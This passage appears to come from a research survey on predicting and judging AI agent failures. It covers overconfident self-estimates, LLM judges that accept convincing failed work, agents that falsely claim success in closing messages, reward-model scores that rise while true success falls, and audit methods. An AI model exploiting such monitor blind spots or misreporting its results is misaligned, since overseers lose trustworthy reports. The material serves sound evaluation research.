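All but one of these averages are too high, most by a wide margin. The AUROCs are low and, with only 100 tasks, very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before the run is 0.50 to 0.75.

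Predicting the model's average success rate for every task would have been more accurate than the best prompted estimates. This constant forecast produces Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for the prompted estimates. At least on tasks like these, a modest record of an agent's past results is therefore enough to make better forecasts than these judges.

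Kaddour and colleagues point out that all three models ranked tasks slightly better before the run than after seeing the patch. None of the differences is statistically significant, but one case shows how a patch can mislead a judge. The task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success because the setting's exact name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a plausible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

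Estimates made during the run were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, and it fell more on average in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their own chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten overestimated it, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they later solved. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence also grew on tasks they failed. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

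The estimates may have drifted in opposite directions because the prompts differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself for an estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the partial trajectory to a separate judge and told it to consider signs of confusion. In both cases, changes in the estimate often reflected how long the agent had been working more than how well it was doing.

An agent that overestimates its chance of success can lose money by accepting work it will fail. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine short coding contracts, one after another, which paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and they told the model the result of every contract it accepted. Even by the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%. The models'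 decisions were consistent with their estimates, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the contracts and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and made roughly no profit.

### Telling the judge to look for bugs

In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, asking judges to look for bugs lowered their average estimate of the chance of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. The share of failed runs that received an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. In one task, the agent had to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. An ordinary review gave the agent's one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct, but the patch failed. The judge that looked for bugs gave it 25%, because it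 found that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

When most runs fail, a lower estimate is more accurate on average, even if the judge has learned nothing about the particular run. That seems to be the only reason GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates improved, since they fell by 11 points on successful runs and 12 points on failed ones. Fitting a curve to its ordinary estimates, which costs almost nothing, calibrated them far better than the new prompt did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed runs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These two judges may have found real bugs, though neither difference is statistically significant. Searching for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

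### Choosing between two attempts

A judge can also compare two attempts without estimating either one's chance of success. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on machine-learning tasks, where running one solution can take up to nine hours. They asked models which of two agent-written solutions to the same task would perform better, using 18,438 pairs from 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that picked the more complex solution.

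These scores are modest, but like within-task AUROC, they compare only attempts at the same task. The judge also had more information than a monitor has early in a run, because it read finished code and a report on the data. On a smaller set, removing the report lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 56.7%.

A judge's weak preference can still be useful when running a candidate solution takes much more time or compute than writing one. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes many solutions, has a judge discard the less promising ones and runs the rest. It converged six times as fast as an agent that ran every solution, and its final results were 6% better.

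### Verdicts on web agents

Most research on judges concerns their verdicts on whether a run succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on runs by web agents. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), its main result was that the judges overestimated success and rule-based checks underestimated it, probably because fixed rules reject correct work that arrives in an unexpected form. The expert labels are fallible too, since two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 test runs they both labelled.

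A judge can overestimate the success rate and still miss many successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25 of 100 runs. A judge that passes 19 of the successes and 12 of the 75 failures will report 31 successes. When most runs fail, even a fairly low rate of false acceptance can produce more false successes than the number of real ones the judge misses.

Long runs seem to be especially hard to judge. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone causes the drop.

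The error also varies between agents. According to Li, *Online-Mind2Web* (Xue and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of web agents, found that judges inflated some agents' success rates more than others'. Li reanalysed 1,106 AgentRewardBench runs and found that one GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which of four agents produced them.

### An ordering agent in production

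*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares automatic judging with human review for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the conversations, which had five to nine customer turns each and were weighted toward difficult situations such as dietary restrictions and cancellations. In one batch, the automatic system caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the system flagged nothing.

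The system did best on errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worst on errors that involved several turns:

- The agent placed an order without a clear confirmation, or ignored a clear one.
- The cart contained items the customer had never requested.
- A customer asked for a human and then said "never mind", but the agent stayed locked in the handover.
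- A customer asked two questions about caffeine and strength and then said to confirm the order, and the agent lost track of which order that was.

In another case, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires knowing whether anything already in the cart contained milk.

However, the recall was zero because the pass-or-fail decision ignored what the language model noticed. The judge rated each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and it could add a note about a suspected bug, but a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, none of which caused a failure. Of these notes, 114 concerned confirmations or the cart, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as problems of brand voice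 because its rubric had no category for such errors.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and letting them affect the decision. This would take little effort, but its benefit is uncertain. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). Many of the notes may therefore have been false alarms. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword without checking them against human labels, so the judge's recall and precision are unknown.

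### Confident closing messages

Agents often end a failed run by saying the work is done. Advani (2026), as described by Li, calls it "false success" when such a confident message misleads the judge. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way even though the refund request returned an error. A judge that relies on the final exchange could easily pass this run, but a check of the database would fail it.

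Li tested whether closing messages have this effect on judges of code, using 100 issues and 21 agents. For each issue and agent, each of three judges saw the patch alone, with the agent's closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Adding the matching message changed the judges' false acceptance rates by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. The 95% intervals exclude average increases above about 3.5 points.

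The results are compatible because the two kinds of judge have different evidence. A patch is the work itself, so the agent's description of it adds little. In customer service, the agent's message may be the most prominent sign that anything happened. Hiding the closing message is therefore probably unnecessary when the judge reads a patch. For work done in a database, checking the final state is a better safeguard than hiding the message.

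### From one agent to the next

A company might test a judge on its current agent, find it accurate enough, and use it to decide whether the next version is better. Li examined this practice with 35 public configurations of the mini-SWE-agent scaffold on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each judge read the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and returned a verdict with a probability. Li compared the verdicts with the test results:

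| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across agents | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

A pass from a lenient judge is weak evidence that the agent succeeded. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash judges its runs with the median error rates, a pass raises the chance of success from 70% to only 76%. A rejection is more informative because it raises the chance of failure from 30% to about 60%.

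The judges were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents, even among failed patches for the same issue. In that comparison, an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failed patches had an average rank correlation of 0.82. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of the OpenHands scaffold on the same issues. A natural explanation is that a strong agent's failed patch looks more like a correct one. If so, a judge would become less useful as agents improve, unless the judge improves too.

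Some of the apparent false acceptances could be due to errors in the tests. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, using the developers' fix for comparison. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of them. These disagreements were no more common among patches from strong agents, so they don't seem to explain the trend. No human has checked the patches yet.

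The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well but were less reliable on close comparisons. Li had chosen 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight comparisons, the judge's results showed a significant improvement where the test results were inconclusive. In three, the tests detected an improvement that the judge's results did not. One change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's configuration and scaffold lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, but two judges' results showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

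A judge can also favour the wrong agent because it applies a different standard from the benchmark's. On the retail tasks of Tau-Bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o to be 17.8 points better. The benchmark's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The official score depends only on the final database, while Li had asked the judge whether the agent followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol arguably answered Li's question correctly, but a company that cared only about correct orders would have chosen the worse agent by relying on its judgment.

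*GAUGE* (Bodhwani and colleagues, 2026), which Li also summarizes, reports similar problems on Tau2-Bench. When two agents had close official scores, judges promoted the lower-scoring one, and recalibrating a judge on one agent did not carry over to another.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra should recover the true success rate. Let $s$ be the share of successful runs that the judge passes and $f$ the share of failed runs that it passes. An agent with true success rate $p$ then has a judged pass rate of

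$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose a company labels the old agent's runs by hand and finds that the judge passes 90% of the successes, 40% of the failures, and 60% of all runs. The corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 40%, which is the true rate.

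The new agent also succeeds 40% of the time, but its failures are more convincing, and the judge passes 55% of them. The judged pass rate is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60, or 69%. If the company corrects this figure using the old error rates, it estimates a success rate of (0.69 − 0.40)/0.50, or 58%. The two agents are equally good, but the correction makes the new one appear 18 points better instead of 9.

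Ameur and colleagues derive the general formula. If the new agent's rates are $s'$ and $f'$, the corrected success rate is wrong by

$$\frac{p\,(s'-s) + (1-p)(f'-f)}{s-f}.$$

The numerator is how much the change in error rates shifts the judged pass rate, which is 9 points in the example. The denominator measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 0.5 in the example, so the correction doubles the error. On Li's pairs of versions, each judge's median denominator was between 0.19 and 0.38, which would multiply the error by 2.6 to 5.3.

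In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Part of this increase comes from sampling noise, which the division in the correction also magnifies. The correction made the average error 5.2 times as large in the real data, compared with 1.7 times in simulations where the judge's errors depended only on the task and the outcome.

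The formula also fails for a judge that never flags anything, like the system Zhang and colleagues studied. Such a judge passes every success and every failure, so $s$ and $f$ are both 1 and the denominator is zero. No correction can estimate the defect rate from its verdicts.

### Auditing a random sample by hand

Li and Ameur and colleagues recommend the same remedy, which is to label a random sample of the new agent's own runs. In its simplest form, the evaluator collects the judge's verdicts on all $N$ runs, labels $n$ of them chosen at random, and computes

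$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} (Y_i - Z_i).$$

Here $Z_i$ is 1 if the judge passes run $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeded, and $A$ is the audited sample. The first term is the judged pass rate, and the second is the judge's average error in the sample. In the example, the judge passes 69% of the new agent's runs. If the judge passed 69 of 100 audited runs but the audit finds that only 40 of the 100 succeeded, the second term is −0.29 and the estimate is 40%.

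A real sample would differ somewhat from these averages, but the estimate has no systematic bias, no matter how the judge's errors depend on the agent. Ameur and colleagues use a version that replaces the judge's verdict with a fitted probability. With this version, the evaluator can audit uncertain runs more often, as long as they fix and record each run's chance of selection.

The method was tested on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Reusing judge error rates biased the estimate of one agent's success rate by 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The simulation included large differences in judge error between agents, so it shows that the method works under those conditions but doesn't show how large the differences usually are.

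An evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when they look decisive needs wider intervals. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recomputed after every run contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checking.

In such an audit, most of the precision comes from the labels. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's intervals for the difference between two versions by only about 5%. On AgentRewardBench, it narrowed them by 13%. Detecting a small difference therefore still requires many labels. Li considers two versions that differ by five percentage points in success rate and have different outcomes on a quarter of 300 tasks. To detect the difference four times out of five, an evaluator would have to label about 217 tasks for both versions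 without a judge, and about 202 with a judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench.

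## Process reward models: scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of a run. Researchers first built such models for mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained one on about 800,000 human labels for the steps of written solutions. Agent developers now use process reward models mainly to choose an agent's next action or to reward it during training. A step score can also help predict that a run will fail, but only if it measures the run's chance of success.

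### Two meanings of a step score

Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely the run is to succeed from that point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the same name for both. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name for models that judge correctness and call the others value models.

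Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a particular jacket in size M and save the receipt, and the shop doesn't accept returns. With invented probabilities, the run might look like this:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the page of the wrong jacket | No | 78% |
| Goes back to the search results | Yes | 80% |
| Opens the page of the right jacket | Yes | 85% |
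| Buys it in size L | No | 0% |
| Saves the receipt | Yes | 0% |

Opening the wrong page is a mistake, but it does little harm because the agent can go back. The agent is right to save the receipt, but the run has already failed by then. Only the last column is a forecast. It gives the probability $q_t$ that Raghu and colleagues defined for a prefix. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its step scores the same way.

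In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that a score should also reflect progress, the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. Buying size L has a progress of −85 percentage points. Progress is useful for choosing or rewarding actions, but it doesn't forecast whether the run will succeed. Saving the receipt after that purchase has a progress of zero, and so does a routine step in a run that is certain to succeed.

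The two meanings are closer in mathematics. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as wrong from its first error onwards, so the model only has to find that error. Under this rule, the run in the jacket example would count as wrong from the first click.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, measured how far step correctness and success come apart in real runs. They had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. After a mistake, the annotators also marked every step that depended on it as incorrect, until the agent fixed the mistake or moved on to an unrelated part of the task. The runs came from four benchmarks:

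| | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | GAIA (research) | BFCL (function calls) | Tau2-Bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps in failed runs | 25.5% | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% |
| Incorrect steps in successful runs | 14.0% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |

Even with this strict rule, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs were correct. The smallest of the five language models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to stop early, before it could make more mistakes.

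### How researchers make the labels

Human labels are slow to collect, and people don't always agree on them. In AgentProcessBench, pairs of annotators saw suggestions from three language models and gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. A separate group without the suggestions matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps in a sample of 100 runs. Such labels measure whether a step is correct, so even a model that learns them well doesn't predict whether the agent will fail the task.

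To label the chance of success, researchers can restart the agent $K$ times from the same state and count how often it succeeds:

$$\hat q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k,$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if continuation $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the label is 0.375. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625 / 8}$, or 0.17, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.69. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 94 continuations. Training can tolerate noisy labels because the errors partly cancel out over many similar prefixes, but 8 continuations reveal little about any single state.

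*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this fraction as a soft label. The common alternative is a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so the hard label in the example is 1 instead of 0.375. If a state has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 8 continuations will still succeed 57% of the time. A hard label therefore records whether success still seems possible, and a model trained on hard labels will greatly overestimate the chance of success.

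Labels from continuations also depend on which model writes the continuations. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematical solutions and tested how well they found the first error, using an F1 score that balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The F1 was 40.1 with continuation labels, 46.5 with labels from a stronger language model on the same 860,000 solutions, and 56.5 with a smaller human-labelled set. They attribute the low score for continuation labels to continuations that reach the right answer from a wrong step. A forecaster should count such recoveries, provided the continuations come from the agent that will do the task.

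Temporal-difference learning avoids the extra continuations. The agent completes each run once, and the label for a step combines the final outcome with the model's own current scores. Without discounting, the version that Xi and colleagues use amounts to

$$\hat q_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^k m_{t+k} + \lambda^n Y,$$

where $m_t$ is the model's score at step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps left and $Y$ is the outcome. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Ten steps before the end, the outcome has a weight of 0.60 and the model's scores share the remaining 0.40. If $\lambda$ were 1, every step would simply get the run's outcome as its label, as in the classifiers trained only on final outcomes.

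In the comparison by Xi and colleagues, continuation labels took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens to produce as temporal-difference labels. An agent guided by a model trained on continuation labels solved 70.5% of tasks in WebShop, the simulated online store, compared with 76.0% for an agent whose model was trained on temporal-difference labels. However, the continuation labels were hard labels based on 16 attempts, so some of the gap may come from labels that overrated steps.

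A stronger language model can also label the steps directly. This is cheap, but on AgentProcessBench three strong models matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the language model and the continuations located the same first error. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

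### Why agents are harder than mathematics

An agent's partial run is much harder to copy and continue from than a partial mathematical solution, which is only text, because the run leaves behind changed files, database entries and running programs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) explains that tools for saving the isolated container in which SWE-agent works can't reliably preserve its background processes. Replaying every command in a fresh container is slow and may not produce the same state, because some commands depend on timing or outside systems.

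Continuations take a lot of compute even when restoring a state is easy. Labeling every step of a 40-step run with 8 continuations per step would take about 6,200 more agent steps if each continuation also ended at step 40.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) avoids restoring states by having the agent play the same text game many times. The label for an action is the average result of all runs that took that action after an identical history. This works when there are few possible commands. Two coding runs will rarely stay identical for more than a few steps, so most averages would probably contain only one run.

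Side effects limit how often an agent can repeat a task outside a simulator. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that an agent can't buy eight non-refundable plane tickets and keep the best one. Similarly, continuing a task eight times in a live email account could send eight emails.

Mistakes also become apparent late, and a useful exploratory step can look pointless until the agent uses what it found. Web-Shepherd, a process reward model for web agents, gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later. The timing of the first mistake varies by task. Fan and colleagues found that many first errors on HotpotQA and GAIA came at the first step, often from badly formatted tool calls, while first errors on Tau2-Bench tended to come later, often from policy violations.

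### From step scores to a forecast for the run

A list of step scores doesn't yet give a single answer about the run. The usual ways to combine them are to take the last score, the minimum, the product or the mean. They can disagree about which of two runs is better:

| Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Run B: 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

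Run A has the higher last score but the lower minimum and product, and the means are equal. Which of these measures to use depends on what the scores represent.

If each score is the chance that the task will succeed, the last score is the forecast, because it already accounts for all the steps so far. Multiplying these scores would count the same risk repeatedly. If each score is instead the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the run contains no mistakes, which is a sensible forecast only when any mistake makes the task fail. The product also falls as the run gets longer. With a score of 0.95 at every step, it is 0.77 after 5 steps and 0.36 after 20, so a long run gets a low forecast even if nothing has gone wrong.

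The minimum suits tasks where a single mistake can ruin the run, but it stays low even if the agent later fixes the mistake. The mean can stay high despite a fatal mistake if most of the other steps are good. In the jacket example, three of the five steps are correct, so the mean correctness is 60% for a run that can't succeed.

Xi and colleagues compare finished runs by the score of the final action, as do Zainullina and colleagues. In their mathematics work, Zhang and colleagues use the product of the step scores. They also found that existing models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer. When that happens, the minimum score works much like the last score and mostly reflects the answer.

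Fan and colleagues compared several rules on GAIA. A judge read eight finished attempts at each question and chose one. It could go by its verdict on the outcome, by the number or share of steps it considered correct, or by its verdict first and the steps second. These are the percentages of questions where the chosen attempt was right:

| Judge | Verdict | Verdict, then steps | Number of correct steps | Share of correct steps |
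|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Step scores added some information to the verdict for all five judges. The percentages appear to come from a set of 53 questions, so one question changes a score by almost two percentage points, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Choosing the most common answer scored 49.1%, about the same as several of these rules.

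The result also depends on whether the judge marks steps wrong because they rely on an earlier mistake. If a mistake at step 3 spoils the rest of a ten-step run, the share of correct steps is 20% when the judge marks the later steps wrong too, and could be 90% when it assesses each step independently. When Fan and colleagues told judges to assess steps independently, the combined rule's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini. It rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which may be worse at tracing which later steps depend on an error.

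### Gains in search and training

Most evidence for agent process reward models comes from how much they help the agent. Two separate 2025 projects are named AgentPRM. Choudhury's version used 3-billion-parameter Llama models for both the agent and the process reward model, and trained them on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each of three rounds, the agent produced 10,000 runs, the reward model learned from them, and the agent trained to get higher scores from the reward model. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Letting the reward model choose among 16 candidate actions at every turn raised it to 91.0%.

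The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues, trained to estimate both the chance of success and progress, guided a search that kept the most promising of several partial runs. With an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B and the widest search, it achieved the following scores:

| Guide for the search | WebShop | BabyAI (grid-world instructions) | TextCraft (crafting items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the final outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
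| Step values without progress | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The improvement is large on WebShop and TextCraft and negligible on BabyAI. All three are simulations, where copying a state is easy.

Web-Shepherd instead starts by writing a checklist of subgoals for the task. At each step, it estimates for every item the probability that the answer is "yes" or "in progress". The score is the average over the $L$ items:

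$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\right].$$

If two of four items are certainly done, one is in progress and one hasn't started, the score is 0.625. The score measures how much of the task is complete, so an agent that has just started an easy task gets a low score even if it is almost certain to succeed.

On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6% to 34.5% and GPT-4o's from 31.5% to 39.4%. When GPT-4o-mini scored the actions instead, using its own checklist, the GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate was 24.2%.

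For software agents, Zainullina and colleagues trained a "critic" on 80,000 runs to estimate the chance of success after an action. They couldn't return the environment to an earlier state, so the critic scored several proposed actions and the agent carried out only the highest-scoring one. They also used the critic to choose among finished runs. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved 22.8% without the critic, 32.4% when the critic chose actions, 37.6% when it picked one of ten finished runs, and 44.1% when it did both. On the full benchmark, a larger search reached 40.8%.

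*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) was less successful. Its training labels came from fixed rules that rewarded behaviour such as opening relevant files, editing the target file and avoiding repetition. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, guidance from the trained model reduced GPT-5 mini's average run from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the share of tasks solved fell from 57% to 51%. The fall could be due to chance, though guidance during a run can do real harm.

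*SWE-MILE* (2026) ties its rewards more closely to the outcome. It credits a step for exposing files needed for the fix and for making previously failing tests pass. These rewards can help train an agent, but they require the list of relevant files and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new task.

### Accuracy as a forecaster

A step score can improve search results without being a good forecast. If a model's scores were 0.3 too high for every action on one task and 0.3 too low for every action on another, a search using those scores would still choose the same actions, but someone who stopped runs with scores below 0.5 would make many mistakes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration in process reward models.

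Search results provide some evidence of a critic's skill that task difficulty can't explain. Zainullina and colleagues' critic compared runs of the same task, and random choice would have left the success rate at 22.8%, so the critic must rank attempts better than chance once they are finished. Its choice of actions during a run is better evidence that it can judge unfinished runs, but it can pick the best of several next actions without knowing whether the run will fail.

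There is little direct evidence of how well step scores predict task outcomes. Xi and colleagues plot AgentPRM's scores and find higher values in successful runs than in failed ones on WebShop and BabyAI, but they give no AUROC or calibration measure. The plot pools tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. For Web-Shepherd, Chae and colleagues plot 30 successful and 30 failed runs. Scores rise steadily in the successful runs and stay fairly flat in the failed ones. The score measures completed subgoals, so it should rise in a run that completes them all. The plot also aligns runs by the fraction of each run completed, so it doesn't show how well the score would predict failure while a run is in progress.

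Dihan and Khan report average scores of 0.4894 for solved tasks and 0.4818 for unsolved ones. This difference is so small that the score is almost useless as a warning of failure. The labeling rules probably explain much of this, because strong agents often open and edit the right code in failed runs too.

Benchmarks of step scoring mostly test whether a model can judge a step's correctness or choose between actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 decisions from tool-using agents, each with a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and many open-weight language models and process reward models built for mathematics or the web scored about 55% or less. The three models trained specifically on tool use did much better, but two of them lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

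In Web-Shepherd's benchmark, a model must pick a human expert's action from five options. The 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd model got every step right in 85% of WebArena trajectories, compared with 15% for GPT-4o with a checklist. All the WebArena results are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the benchmark has only about 20 WebArena trajectories. For agents that operate a desktop computer, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two benchmarks that compare step judgments with human labels.

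Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, the best of 20 judges on AgentProcessBench, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it correctly located the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Judges with higher step accuracy also tended to judge the whole run better (a correlation of 0.81). But the judges read complete trajectories, so they could use later events to decide whether an early step was a mistake.

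A direct test would record the score after a fixed number of steps on new tasks, then compare it with the outcomes using within-task AUROC and the Brier score. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a version of the Brier score for robots, and the same measure would work for software agents.

The test would need repeating whenever the agent changes, especially if the agent has been trained to maximize the score. In one of Choudhury's training runs, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the process reward model's scores kept rising.

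## Failures that the agent and its checker both miss

An agent and its judge can both be wrong about the same run, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and a judge gives the right verdict on 80% of the runs. If the judge errs at the same rate on failures and successes, it passes 4 failures and 64 successes, so 6% of its 68 approvals are failed runs. If it instead passes 12 failures and rejects 8 successes, it is still right 80% of the time, but 14% of its 84 approvals are failed runs.

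In the second case the errors are correlated, meaning that the judge is more likely to be wrong when the agent has failed. Let $a$ be the agent's failure rate, $e$ the judge's error rate, and $r$ the correlation between the agent's failures and the judge's errors. The share of all runs that the agent fails and the judge passes is

$$m = ae + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,e(1-e)}.$$

When $a$ and $e$ are both 0.2, this equals $0.04 + 0.16r$. The correlation $r$ is 0 for the judge that misses 4 failures and 0.5 for the judge that misses 12.

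Real judges can be this bad or worse. For an agent that solves 70% of its tasks, the median error rates Li measured on coding patches imply a correlation of about 0.58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.18 for GPT-6 Sol.

A correlation like this can occur even if the judge and the agent don't share a blind spot, meaning a kind of failure that both tend to miss. A judge that passes almost everything also makes most of its errors on failures, no matter which agent produced them. A stricter threshold can correct that leniency, but it can't help a judge notice a bug it doesn't understand. To find a shared blind spot, researchers have to check whether a judge misses more failures from models similar to itself than from different ones.

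### Models often give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer wrongly. Counting only these joint errors keeps accurate models from appearing similar just because both are usually right. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

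Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

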